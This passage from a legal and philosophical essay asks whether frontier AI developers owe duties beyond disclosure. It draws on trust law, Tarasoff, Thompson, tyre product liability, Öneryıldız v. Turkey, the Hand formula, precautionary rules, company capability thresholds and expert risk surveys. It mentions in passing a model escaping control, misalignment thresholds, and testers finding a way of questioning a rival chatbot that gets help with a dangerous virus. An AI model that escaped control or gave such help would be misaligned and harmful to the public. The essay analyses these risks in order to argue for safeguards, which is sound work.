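2. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, so that its own interest doesn't shape its judgement.
3. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity.

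His practical proposals all aim at the second step. He would separate the staff responsible for engagement figures from those who design what affects users, bring in independent reviewers, record the reasons for decisions, and make particular people answerable for them. He doubts that this will be enough when a company trains its assistant on the same engagement figures that create the conflict. Under his order of steps, which doesn't include disclosure, the activity has to end if the conflict can't be neutralised.

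Lange also argues that disclosure sometimes fails to satisfy even the duty of candour. If a developer only warns people when they sign up that assistants tend to flatter their users, they will forget the warning or assume that the present conversation is an exception. So he argues that the assistant itself has to stop flattering them. For other facts, such as a coming change to the assistant, candour only requires the developer to tell people in good time and give reasons.

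### Whether it extends to the public

Lange treats fiduciary duties as owed to specific beneficiaries and takes no position on what a developer owes society. Marks also confines the duties to particular deployments. Boine's draft paper *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (2023) goes further and includes people who don't know a company is using AI on them, such as someone whose news feed an algorithm arranges. That is still a much smaller group than everyone AI could endanger.

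Some of Lange's conditions fit the public well. A developer controls dangers that affect people who have never heard of it and who have even less chance than its users of checking its work. The undertaking is harder to establish, because a bystander hasn't talked to an assistant that seemed to care about her and may not have relied on the developer for anything.

Public promises might fill the gap. OpenAI says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, and Anthropic says it exists largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers. These are still promises even though they are made to everyone, and legislators have arguably relied on such promises by letting large developers write the safety frameworks that the law then holds them to. But if the duty came only from what a company had said, a developer that had never claimed to care about the public would owe it less than one that had, which is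 strange when both expose people to the same danger.

So Lange's argument, as he makes it, doesn't make developers fiduciaries for the public. The reasoning behind his duty of care might still apply to developers. He reasons that someone who alone can discover and control a danger should look for it and act on what they find, which seems just as persuasive when the person at risk is a stranger. But that reasoning may not require the idea of a trustee.

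### Does trusteeship add anything?

The sceptic objects that everyone already has a duty not to endanger other people. A company that knows its product is likely to kill someone shouldn't sell it, whether or not anyone calls the company a trustee. Boine gives the objection some support, writing that a fiduciary's duty of care "mostly involves not causing harm". Some legal scholars go further and see nothing especially moral in fiduciary duties. Benthall and Shekman describe the view of Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who treat these duties as the terms people would have agreed to if negotiating a complete contract hadn't been too costly. On that view, it is hard to see how a developer could be a fiduciary for people it has never dealt with.

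The sceptic is right about the clearest cases. If a developer's tests show that its own model would probably help someone start an epidemic, the ordinary duty not to endanger people is reason enough to hold the model back, and calling the developer a trustee adds little.

The difference between trust law and ordinary negligence matters more when the developer doesn't yet know whether there is a danger. Ordinary care does require some checking, and courts have held tugboat owners liable for not carrying a radio that would have warned them of a storm. But a negligence claim usually requires that someone has already been harmed, whereas a trustee can be in breach for failing to investigate even if no harm has occurred. When harm could not be repaired or compensated, a duty that applies beforehand is worth much more than one that courts enforce only afterwards.

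A trustee's duty also differs from the ordinary duty in how it treats profit. Someone under the ordinary duty can weigh the cost of a precaution against the danger it would prevent, and a company will naturally include lost sales in that cost. A trustee may not let her own gain decide the matter. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture that she personally profits from. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because her judgement was compromised when she chose it. A developer that released a model after weighing the public's risk against its own revenue would be open to the same criticism, even if nothing went wrong.

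### A danger in a rival's model

The sceptic's position is hardest to defend when a developer learns of a danger that it did nothing to create. Suppose its testers try a competitor's publicly available chatbot and find a way of asking questions that gets usable help with a dangerous virus. English and American law generally don't require a bystander to rescue a stranger, so the developer's ordinary legal duty would probably let it keep quiet.

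If a neighbour's wall is about to fall on the sisters' flats, the trustee has to do something about it, although it isn't her wall. The sceptic can reply that ordinary morality goes beyond the law here, since anyone who can save lives by making a phone call ought to make it. That reasoning requires the call, but it doesn't so clearly require the developer to look for such dangers or to give a competitor an expensive safeguard, and a trustee might have to do both.

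A developer that took on this duty would first repeat the test to confirm that the danger was real. It couldn't read its competitor's logs, so it might never learn whether anyone had used the trick. It would then tell the competitor privately, and tell a public authority if the competitor did nothing. It would also check whether its own model had the same weakness, and offer to share whatever had fixed it. But it couldn't withdraw the competitor's model. Most of what it could do is tell the right people, which makes it much more like the weather office than the engineer with the sluices.

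The developer also has a conflict of interest, because bad news about a competitor may bring it customers. Lange doesn't discuss this case, but his order fits it fairly well. The developer can't eliminate its interest in the competitor's failure, but it can neutralise that interest by giving the evidence to an independent evaluator, who could confirm the finding before anyone publicised it. If that were impossible, the third step, stopping, would need care, because it can't mean keeping quiet about a lethal danger. The developer could stop judging its competitor and hand the evidence to someone with nothing to gain.

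Trust law has a stronger rule for trustees of the same trust. Each must take reasonable care to prevent a breach by the others. If frontier developers were joint trustees for the public, they would have to police each other. But nobody has appointed them jointly, and a company with a legal duty to restrain its competitors could easily use that duty as a pretext for restraining them for other reasons.

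### When a trustee cannot do its duty

A trustee may be unable to do what the trust requires because she lacks the skill or has a conflict of interest she can't escape. She can hire an expert, let a co-trustee decide, or ask a court for directions. She can also resign. The usual rule in the United States allows this if the terms of the trust permit it, the beneficiaries agree, or a court approves, and many states now let her leave on thirty days' notice. After resigning, she must keep protecting the property until someone takes over, and she remains liable for earlier breaches.

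Anthropic has warned investors that progress might outrun its safeguards, but it hasn't said that this has happened. If it did happen, a trustee in Anthropic's position couldn't just report it and carry on as before. She would have to get help, stop taking on more than she could manage, or give up the role.

For a developer, resigning would mean giving up frontier models. It would have to keep the weights of its existing models secure and pass what it knew about their dangers to somebody competent to use that knowledge. Selling everything to the highest bidder would be like a trustee handing over flats with a dangerous boiler to a buyer who planned to leave it on. No court is ready to appoint a successor, and the company most eager to take over might be the least careful one. This gives a developer a reason to stay, though a company that simply wanted to stay would give the same reason.

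Directors and researchers can resign on their own, and a well-explained departure can alert people to a danger. It also removes a worried person from the company's decision-making. A director who resigns over a model she thinks unsafe, without first voting against its release, has given up the power that made her responsible. The same would be true of a trustee who left the flats without turning off the boiler, even if her resignation letter described the danger frankly.

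## When courts require protection as well as a warning

A trustee must act on a danger because she accepted a role that requires it. Courts have sometimes required more than a warning from defendants who accepted no such role, and a frontier AI developer is more like some of those defendants than like a trustee.

### A patient's threat to kill

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist, Lawrence Moore, asked the campus police to help commit Poddar for observation. They detained him, decided he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered staff to destroy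 the notes, and stopped any attempt to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home, and killed her soon after she returned.

That is her parents' account, which no trial had tested when the case reached the Supreme Court of California. The court had to decide only whether they would have a claim if it were true, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) it held that they would. People normally have no legal duty to control someone else's behaviour or to warn those it threatens. Courts make an exception for anyone who has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, as a therapist has with a patient. Courts had already held doctors liable for failing to tell a patient's family that he had a contagious disease.

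The majority said the therapist had to "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim". Depending on the case, that might mean warning her, calling the police, or taking whatever other steps were reasonably necessary. In an earlier opinion in the same case, which FindLaw reproduces, the matching heading refers to a "negligent failure to warn". In 1976 the judges changed it to a failure to protect. Someone with a duty to protect may have to do more after the warning arrives, which a duty only to warn would not require.

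The therapists had told the police, who had the power to detain Poddar, but the majority thought this didn't settle the matter. Once the police had released him, the therapists knew that a man they believed dangerous was at large, and the parents could argue that reasonable care then required the therapists to warn his target. A developer that reports a danger to a state office and sees nothing happen is in a similar position.

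But *Tarasoff* gives less support for duties beyond disclosure than its wording suggests. The parents also claimed that the therapists should have had Poddar confined, but the court dismissed that claim because a statute protects public employees from liability for such decisions. It never decided whether reasonable care would have required confinement. The parents were left with a claim about the failure to warn, even though the case established a duty to protect. Justice Stanley Mosk, who agreed with the result, doubted that the therapists should have had to do more than notify the police.

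California's legislature later narrowed the duty. Under section 43.92 of its Civil Code, a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police, so California treats disclosure as enough in this situation. That seems sensible when a single person is in danger, since the victim can leave town and the police have only one person to look for.

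### A threat to any child in the neighbourhood

James F., a boy of nearly 18, had been in the custody of Alameda County for 18 months. The county knew that he was violent towards young children, and that he had said he would kill one in his neighbourhood if released, though he didn't say which. The county sent him home to his mother on temporary leave without telling her, the police or the neighbours about the threat. Within a day he murdered a small boy who lived a few doors away.

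In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the Supreme Court of California ruled against the boy's parents, holding by five votes to two that the county had no duty to warn of nonspecific threats against nonspecific victims. The majority thought such warnings would do little good. California had more than 315,000 people on probation, and if officials announced every release of someone who had made a vague threat, people would stop paying attention. The majority also reasoned that most parents already told their children to beware of strangers, and that telling the police would help only if the police had a duty to act, which they didn't. It doubted that a mother would tell the neighbours that her son was dangerous.

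The judges also worried about false alarms, and quoted a calculation from a law review comment. Suppose that one person in a thousand will kill, and that a test distinguishes future killers from everyone else with 95% accuracy. If 100,000 people take the test, it identifies 95 of the 100 future killers but also wrongly flags 4,995 people who will not kill.

Justice Mathew Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He thought the majority had confused the duty with one way of meeting it. Even if the county couldn't identify a victim to warn, reasonable care might still require something else. The county could have told James's mother, who might then have watched him closely and kept him away from small children. Tobriner cited a case in which a government agency had placed a psychiatric patient on a farm without telling the farmer about the patient's background. The patient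 borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her. As Tobriner read the case, the court held the agency liable for failing to tell the farmer to supervise the patient.

A developer's warning about catastrophic risk looks much like the notices the majority thought useless, because it goes to everybody and suggests no precaution an ordinary person could take. The majority concluded from the uselessness of such notices that the county owed no warning, while Tobriner concluded that it owed something more useful.

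A company would find it hard to rely on the majority's reasoning. The most obvious way to protect the boy was to keep James in custody, but the court couldn't consider that because state law gives public bodies immunity for decisions to release offenders. The legislature set up parole and probation knowing that some people would reoffend, and accepted that risk on the public's behalf. No legislature has accepted the risks of frontier models in this way. A defender of disclosure might answer that California and New York came close with their transparency acts, but New York's act expressly preserves developers' other duties.

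### A tyre with a clear warning label

Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel rim when the tyre exploded and injured him. A label on the tyre, with red and yellow highlights and a picture of a worker thrown into the air, warned people never to put it on a rim of that size, never to inflate it without a machine or cage to hold it down, and never to lean over it. Martinez did all three. He had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim, so he assumed that the sizes matched, and his employer hadn't given him a working machine.

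Martinez argued that the manufacturer, Uniroyal Goodrich, should have used a stronger bead, the ring of steel wire that holds a tyre to its rim. He didn't complain about the label. Goodrich's bead had a splice where it tended to break. One of the company's experts testified that this kind of bead might fail at 60 pounds per square inch, while a bead wound from a single strand would hold until at least 130. The technology for the stronger bead had been widely available since 1975, and a competitor adopted it in 1977. In 1976 one of the companies that later merged to form Goodrich tested a mismatched tyre until it exploded, with the stated purpose of gathering evidence "for use in lawsuits involving broken beads". Goodrich put the stronger bead in some of its truck tyres in 1991, a year after it made the tyre that injured Martinez.

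Goodrich relied on an older rule from the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts. It let a seller assume that customers would read and obey a warning, so a product that was safe when used as directed was not defective. The institute's newer Restatement on product liability rejects this rule. If a manufacturer can reasonably design a danger out, it must do so rather than leave a significant part of the risk to a warning, because some users will never see the warning and others will be careless or have little reason to obey it. The newer Restatement gives the example of a refuse worker who slips off the back step of a moving truck and catches his foot in the compactor. The truck has a warning in large red letters, but it can't protect him once he has lost his balance.

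In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court adopted the newer rule and upheld the verdict for Martinez by five votes to four. The dissenters would have ruled that the label made the tyre reasonably safe, because Martinez could have followed it and very few people had reported accidents with tyres that carried it. The majority accepted that a warning counts in a manufacturer's favour, but let the jury weigh it against the available design.

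Many developers' terms of use forbid customers to make weapons. Such a rule is like the warning label on the tyre, except that the person it addresses may intend the harm. If a developer could block help with making weapons without making the model much worse for other users, it would have little excuse under product law for relying on the rule alone.

The same law helps the developer if no safer design exists. A Texas statute requires an injured person to prove that there was a safer alternative, and the Texas Supreme Court held in *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak* that the product's risks must also outweigh its usefulness. Texas doesn't make a manufacturer destroy a product's usefulness to make it safe. Under the Restatement, a good warning is normally enough if the manufacturer can't reasonably remove a danger. One comment mentions courts that would go further for extremely dangerous products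 with very little use, but that hardly describes a frontier model. These rules are probably the best legal support for the view that disclosure is enough. They suit tyres, whose worst accidents hurt a few people, but the judges who developed them weren't thinking about a product that could kill millions.

### A rubbish tip above a slum

From the early 1970s, Istanbul's city council ran a rubbish tip on a hillside at Ümraniye. The nearest houses were then about three and a half kilometres away, but poor families later built homes without permission right up to its edge. In May 1991, experts appointed by a local court reported that the rotting waste was producing methane and that the tip had no means of preventing an explosion. Within weeks the report reached the four councils involved, the governor and the prime minister's environment office. The environment office called for repairs. The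 city council asked the court to set the report aside, and in 1992 it opposed the district mayor's request to close the tip.

On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, and the waste slid down the hill and buried about ten homes. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that states have breached the European Convention on Human Rights.

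In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had breached its duty to protect life. Officials knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to the people living near a rubbish tip, so they had to take whatever practical measures were "necessary and sufficient" to protect them, especially since the authorities had set up the tip and allowed it to operate. The government argued that Öneryıldız had chosen to live there illegally, and that moving thousands of people or the whole site would have taken years of planning. The judges agreed that they couldn't impose an impossible or disproportionate burden, but a system to extract the gas would have been affordable, and Turkey's own regulations required one. Officials had also tolerated the illegal homes for years, taxed the residents and charged them for public services.

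The Court also considered whether informing the residents would have been enough. The government couldn't show that anyone had told them about the risk, which already counted against it. The judges added that, without more practical measures, respecting the residents' right to information "would not have been sufficient to absolve the State of its responsibilities". They didn't strictly need to decide this, because nobody had informed the residents, but it was the considered view of 17 judges and the most direct answer any of these courts gave to the question.

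A month after the explosion, the district council told the press, "We knew it and were expecting it." It said it had spent four years asking the city, the ministries and the courts to have the tip removed. The prosecutor's experts still assigned it a quarter of the blame, because it had neither kept an empty zone around the tip nor acted to stop people from building there, though it could have done both itself. (They assigned another quarter to the residents, which the Strasbourg judges didn't accept.)

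Four years later, in *Budayeva v. Russia*, the same court applied this reasoning to mudslides that hit a mountain town. It again found a breach, but said that states should have more latitude with natural hazards than with dangerous human activities. The Convention binds governments, so Öneryıldız could not have used it to sue a private company that ran the tip. But it does require governments to regulate dangerous activities, and the regulations must make everyone involved take practical measures to protect the people at risk. A European government that let companies run a dangerous activity and required only honesty from them could itself be in breach.

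### What took courts beyond a warning

Control over the source of the danger mattered in all these cases. Goodrich made the tyre, and the Turkish authorities ran the tip. The campus police in Berkeley had held Poddar only briefly, and the court decided that they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff, so they owed her no warning. Tarasoff's parents might also have relied on a rule in the second Restatement, under which anyone who realises that his earlier act has created an unreasonable risk must take reasonable care to prevent harm. The California judges declined to apply it to the police, citing problems of causation and public policy. The rule fairly well describes a developer that releases a model and later finds it can help people make weapons.

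A developer controls any model whose weights it has kept private. It could object that the danger comes from people who misuse the model, and that the law doesn't usually hold people responsible for crimes others commit. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should keep a responsibility for misuse similar to that of a nuclear operator, which remains liable for harm other people cause if it failed to take adequate security measures. The objection doesn't apply if the model itself escapes control, since no other person is involved.

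Courts are less consistent about whether it matters that the people at risk could have protected themselves. The Strasbourg judges doubted that informing the people who lived under the tip would have done much good, and most of those people presumably had nowhere better to go. The Thompsons couldn't protect themselves either, but the California judges treated that as a reason not to require a warning. The difference is that the Strasbourg judges could ask whether the authorities should have made the tip safe, while the California judges couldn't ask whether the county should have kept James in custody, because the county was immune from liability for releasing him. Developers have no such immunity, so a court that thought a public warning useless could still ask what else the developer might have done.

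The answer would depend on whether a safer course was feasible, and developers meet that test only in part. Some precautions are well understood, such as blocking requests about dangerous viruses, testing for longer, or keeping a model's weights private. But there may be no reliable safeguard against loss of control, and the only safer course might be not to release the model, or not to build it. No court in these cases ordered anything so drastic. Goodrich had to use a better bead, but it didn't have to stop selling tyres. The Strasbourg judges didn't have to decide whether Istanbul should have closed the tip, because pipes to let out the gas would have been enough. So the judgments support a duty to adopt affordable safeguards much more firmly than a duty to give up a valuable product.

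Product law also starts late, because a product has to leave the manufacturer's hands before it can injure a customer. Kierans and colleagues point out that AI risks emerge during development, when a model might escape or someone might steal it. *Öneryıldız* fits that stage better, since the Court's demands covered setting up and running a dangerous activity.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier flagged her conversations with ChatGPT for a disturbing fascination with extreme violence and suspended her account, but reportedly didn't tell the police. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, used the case in an article for The Conversation to ask whether AI companies should have a duty like the one in *Tarasoff*, which most American states now recognise in some form.

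The case reverses the usual question about developers, which is whether they must act as well as disclose. OpenAI acted on what it knew by suspending the user's access to ChatGPT, the one thing it controlled, but disclosed nothing. The suspension may have stopped ChatGPT from making matters worse, but the user remained free and turned out to be dangerous. Moore was in much the same position after the police released Poddar, when the most useful thing he could do was tell someone.

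It's less obvious whom OpenAI should have told. Nothing in Lior's account suggests that the attacker named a target, and the *Thompson* majority would have required no warning in that case, even to the police. Tobriner would have looked for whoever was best placed to intervene, which might have meant the police or her family. Neither opinion binds a Canadian court, and we can't know whether a call would have prevented the attack.

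Lior argues that requiring AI companies in the United States to report threats would raise fewer difficulties than requiring therapists to do so, because the companies' privacy rules are much weaker than therapists' duty of confidentiality. But Lior also notes that the people who review flagged conversations aren't clinicians, and that platforms have hundreds of millions of users. The problem of false alarms in *Thompson* becomes much worse at that scale. If one user in a million among 500 million were going to kill, a test with 95% accuracy would find 475 of those 500 people and wrongly flag about 25 million others. Lior proposes a narrow duty that would apply only after the system had flagged someone and a human had reviewed the conversation, starting with the most serious and credible threats. Human review would reduce false alarms, but reviewers would still have to read a great many private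 conversations.

She also warns that companies might monitor less to avoid learning anything that would oblige them to act. The *Tarasoff* majority addressed this problem for therapists by making them liable if they should have recognised the danger under the standards of their profession, even if they didn't. Mosk objected that psychiatrists had no reliable standard for predicting violence. The people who review chatbot conversations don't yet have a settled professional standard, so a court would have to develop one before it could hold a company responsible for what it chose not to look for.

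## How much risk, and how much certainty, triggers a duty to act

The Turkish authorities had an expert report on the methane in their rubbish tip, and a mismatched tyre had exploded in a test run by one of Goodrich's predecessors. Frontier developers seldom have evidence that definite. They have tests of what a model can do, arguments about what a later model might do, and staff who disagree about how worried to be.

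A developer has to decide when evidence of risk requires it to do more than publish. It could weigh the burden of a precaution against the loss it would probably prevent, or take precautions before anyone has proved the danger. It could treat any serious risk to people who haven't agreed to it as something it must justify to them. Or it could wait until a model reaches a dangerous capability named in its safety framework. These tests can lead to different decisions about the same model.

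### Weighing the cost against the expected loss

In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. Men from a tug adjusted the ropes badly, all six barges drifted away, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the Anna C. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but the man employed to look after her had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and she sank.

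In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered whether a barge's owner shared the blame after the barge broke away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L, the expected loss. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held only that, in a harbour that busy, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless that person had an excuse for being away.

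The same reasoning can apply to a developer deciding whether to delay a release. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that the delay costs $10 billion and the catastrophe would kill one million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion. A delay rarely removes a risk altogether, so its value depends on how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe. Here the delay breaks even if it lowers that probability by 0.1 percentage points ($10 billion divided by $10 trillion), for example from 1% to 0.9%.

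| Change to the illustration | Cost of delay | Loss | Smallest reduction in probability that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $10 trillion | 0.1 points (1 in 1,000) |
| The delay costs ten times as much | $100 billion | $10 trillion | 1 point |
| Each life is valued at $1 million | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 1 point |
| A financial loss and no deaths | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10 points |
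| All 8 billion people die | $10 billion | $80,000 trillion | 1 in 8 million |

The size of the catastrophe matters far more than anything else in the table. An incident that only just met California's definition, with $1 billion of damage, wouldn't justify a delay costing $10 billion, even if the delay were certain to prevent it. The case for waiting also depends on how much risk the delay would remove, not on the total risk. Under the formula, a 0.2% risk that three months of safety work would remove is enough to justify waiting, while a 20% risk that waiting can't reduce is not.

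### What the sum leaves out

A delay also holds back benefits. If the model would have led to a medicine that saved 10,000 people during the delay, then at $10 million a life, the cost in the illustration rises from $10 billion to $110 billion. The delay then has to lower the probability by 1.1 points to be justified. A rival could also release a similar model in the meantime, which might cancel most of that reduction in probability.

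Expected harm doesn't account for who bears the risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion after he finishes, or let the gas out, which exposes 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each. Sending the repairman minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 rather than 10, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because it would be unfair to him. With AI, the risk falls on nearly everyone while a few companies collect the revenue, and the expected harm would be the same if they shared that revenue equally with everyone.

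The calculation also doesn't distinguish losses that money can compensate for, such as a sunken barge, from losses that it can't. Putting a price on each life makes the arithmetic possible, but a company still couldn't compensate for a million deaths.

Hansson also objects that averages are a good guide only when similar decisions recur. If compulsory seat belts would cut a region's yearly road deaths from 400 to 300, a regulator can be fairly sure of saving about 100 people each year. But a single gamble with everyone's life is not repeated, so its losses cannot average out.

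Counting delayed benefits and rivals makes a delay harder to justify, while counting unfairness and irreparable loss makes it easier, so the formula can't settle a close case. It's more useful for identifying clear cases, such as when a delay would do little harm and the worst outcome is enormous.

### Precaution before proof

Factories used asbestos for decades while scientists argued over whether it caused lung disease, and by the time they had proof it was too late for many workers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a family of rules that cases like this led to. The Rio Declaration, adopted by a United Nations conference in 1992, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists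 at Wingspread in the United States went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

Neither the Rio Declaration nor the Wingspread Statement binds AI developers, and the Rio rule is about how states protect the environment. But they illustrate a weaker and a stronger form that a precautionary duty could take. Under the Rio version, a developer can't use incomplete evidence as an excuse for inaction. Under the Wingspread version, it must also show that its model is safe enough.

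Philosophers have tried to make the idea more exact with a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, it would be absurdly timid, since it would have people give up very large gains to avoid a slightly worse worst case. Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
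2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
3. The riskier options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Gardiner's precautionary rule applies when four conditions hold: there are no reliable probabilities, decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and those outcomes are realistic. Frontier AI clearly meets the first and third conditions, and people disagree about the fourth. The second is the hardest to meet, because a seriously ill person may care about little except the gains from AI. For most people, a short delay only postpones those gains, so Gardiner's rule supports a delay better than it supports abandoning the technology.

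Irreversibility is a reason for caution that doesn't depend on maximin. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision-maker expects to learn more and one option can't be undone, the reversible options have extra value. By that reasoning, holding a model back for more tests has extra value because published weights can't be recalled. But waiting can also be irreversible. Greenhouse gases build up while governments wait for better evidence, and a dying patient may not survive a delay.

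### A right not to be put at risk

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether imposing a slight risk of harm on someone violates their rights if the harm itself would. If it always did, nobody could rightfully drive through a town, since every driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

One way to limit a right against having risks imposed on you is to set a probability below which it doesn't apply. Another is to let people impose risks if they compensate those affected. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the right seems to fail unless there is a good account of the threshold. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder agrees that the right must be qualified, but thinks an ethics based on rights can't treat imposing risks as generally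 harmless.

Compensation doesn't help when no payment could make up for the catastrophe. A threshold below which a risk is small enough to ignore is more promising. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He adds that people's acceptance of these levels doesn't prove that they are acceptable.

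Road risks are also easier to justify because almost everyone who bears them benefits from the roads. A developer could argue that everyone will benefit from AI too, but it would have to show that the people most exposed will get a fair share of the benefits.

Under the rights-based test, a duty to act arises earlier than under the formula. A developer that imposes a serious risk on people who haven't agreed to it owes them a justification, even if the total benefits exceed the expected loss. Publishing its reasons would be part of that, but if the reasons are bad, the developer also has to reduce the risk.

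### Capability thresholds

Companies' own frameworks almost never use probabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set them for halting development.

OpenAI's framework has two levels for biological and chemical danger. A model reaches "High" when it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. Meta says in its framework that it will stop development if a model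 reaches the framework's critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk.

The main advantage of these thresholds is that they can be tested. Testers can find out whether novices do better at a laboratory task with a model's help, but nobody can observe a 0.1-point fall in the chance of an epidemic. With a threshold, staff also know in advance what result would oblige them to act, which makes it harder to explain the result away.

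But a company can set thresholds only for dangers it has thought of, and companies' lists differ. Google DeepMind's included harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Crossing a threshold usually requires safeguards that reduce the risk "sufficiently", and the company needs one of the other tests to decide how much remaining risk is too much.

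### Häggström's taxi

Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines someone in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead begins to open for a ship, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, but any sane passenger would refuse because it has a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to release GPT-5. Altman also had a harmless purpose, and his useful product carried a chance of harm vastly greater than its benefit. Häggström admits three differences: nobody knows the probability in the AI case, the stakes are far greater, and the driver asked his passengers first. He argues that each strengthens Altman's obligation to hold back.

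The difference in permission does seem to matter, though it is hard to say what would count as asking eight billion people. It is less clear whether the other two differences matter. An unknown probability may be far below 1% as well as far above it, so ignorance calls for restraint only if we add a precautionary rule or put the burden of proof on the driver. Häggström puts the burden on developers, who he says must show convincingly before deployment that the risk is small.

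The stakes are larger on both sides. Suppose the taxi is an ambulance, and the patient has a 10% chance of dying if it waits five minutes. Waiting then causes 0.1 expected deaths, while jumping causes 0.04 among the four people aboard. The jump is no longer insane, although the relatives should still have a say. Someone who hopes that AI will cure a fatal disease is like someone in the ambulance, while most other people are like passengers in the taxi.

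The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wouldn't halt AI development if it carried less than a 2% chance of human extinction, because other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Häggström, following Aaronson, calls this figure a "Faust parameter" and warns against applying it to each release separately. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of survival would fall below half after 35 releases. The risks may not be independent, since a safe release is some evidence that similar models are safe. But a company that approves every model on the ground that its own contribution is small could still take part in a very large total risk.

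OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month, and the fact that no catastrophe followed doesn't show the decision was right. Hansson describes an engineer who leaves a bridge unreinforced despite a 50% chance that it will collapse under a heavy load. If the bridge happens to hold, that doesn't vindicate her. Häggström makes a similar point about the first nuclear test in 1945. Some physicists on the project had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but wrote that further work was highly desirable. We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire, but those in charge didn't know that when they went ahead with the test.

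A long run of safe releases is evidence against a high risk for each one. If every frontier model so far had carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of twenty safe releases in a row would have been about 12%. Häggström puts the current risk in double digits but doesn't derive the figure, which is more plausible for AI development as a whole than for any model already on sale.

His comparison still seriously weakens the view that disclosure is enough. Honesty would not excuse a driver who announced a one in four chance of crashing and then jumped. To defend himself, he would have to argue that the true chance was lower, that the gain was worth the risk, or that somebody else would have driven them over anyway.

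### Who has put a number on the risk

The one-in-four figure is Amodei's. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* repeats it without giving any reasoning, and Häggström cites a 2023 interview in which Amodei gave a range of 10% to 25%. The figure is best read as one well-placed person's judgement. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Altman said that taking something like a 10% chance of that by the end of the decade would be "unacceptable", which sets a limit on acceptable risk but does not estimate the actual risk.

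The broadest recent survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations took no additional precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

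"Catastrophic" was defined unusually broadly here, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Amodei's fear that AI agents might soon take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, would qualify even if nobody died. In the illustration, to be worthwhile, a $10 billion delay has to reduce the probability of a $100 billion loss by a hundred times as much as it would have to reduce the probability of a million deaths, so a single percentage that covers both is hard to use.

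| Who | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
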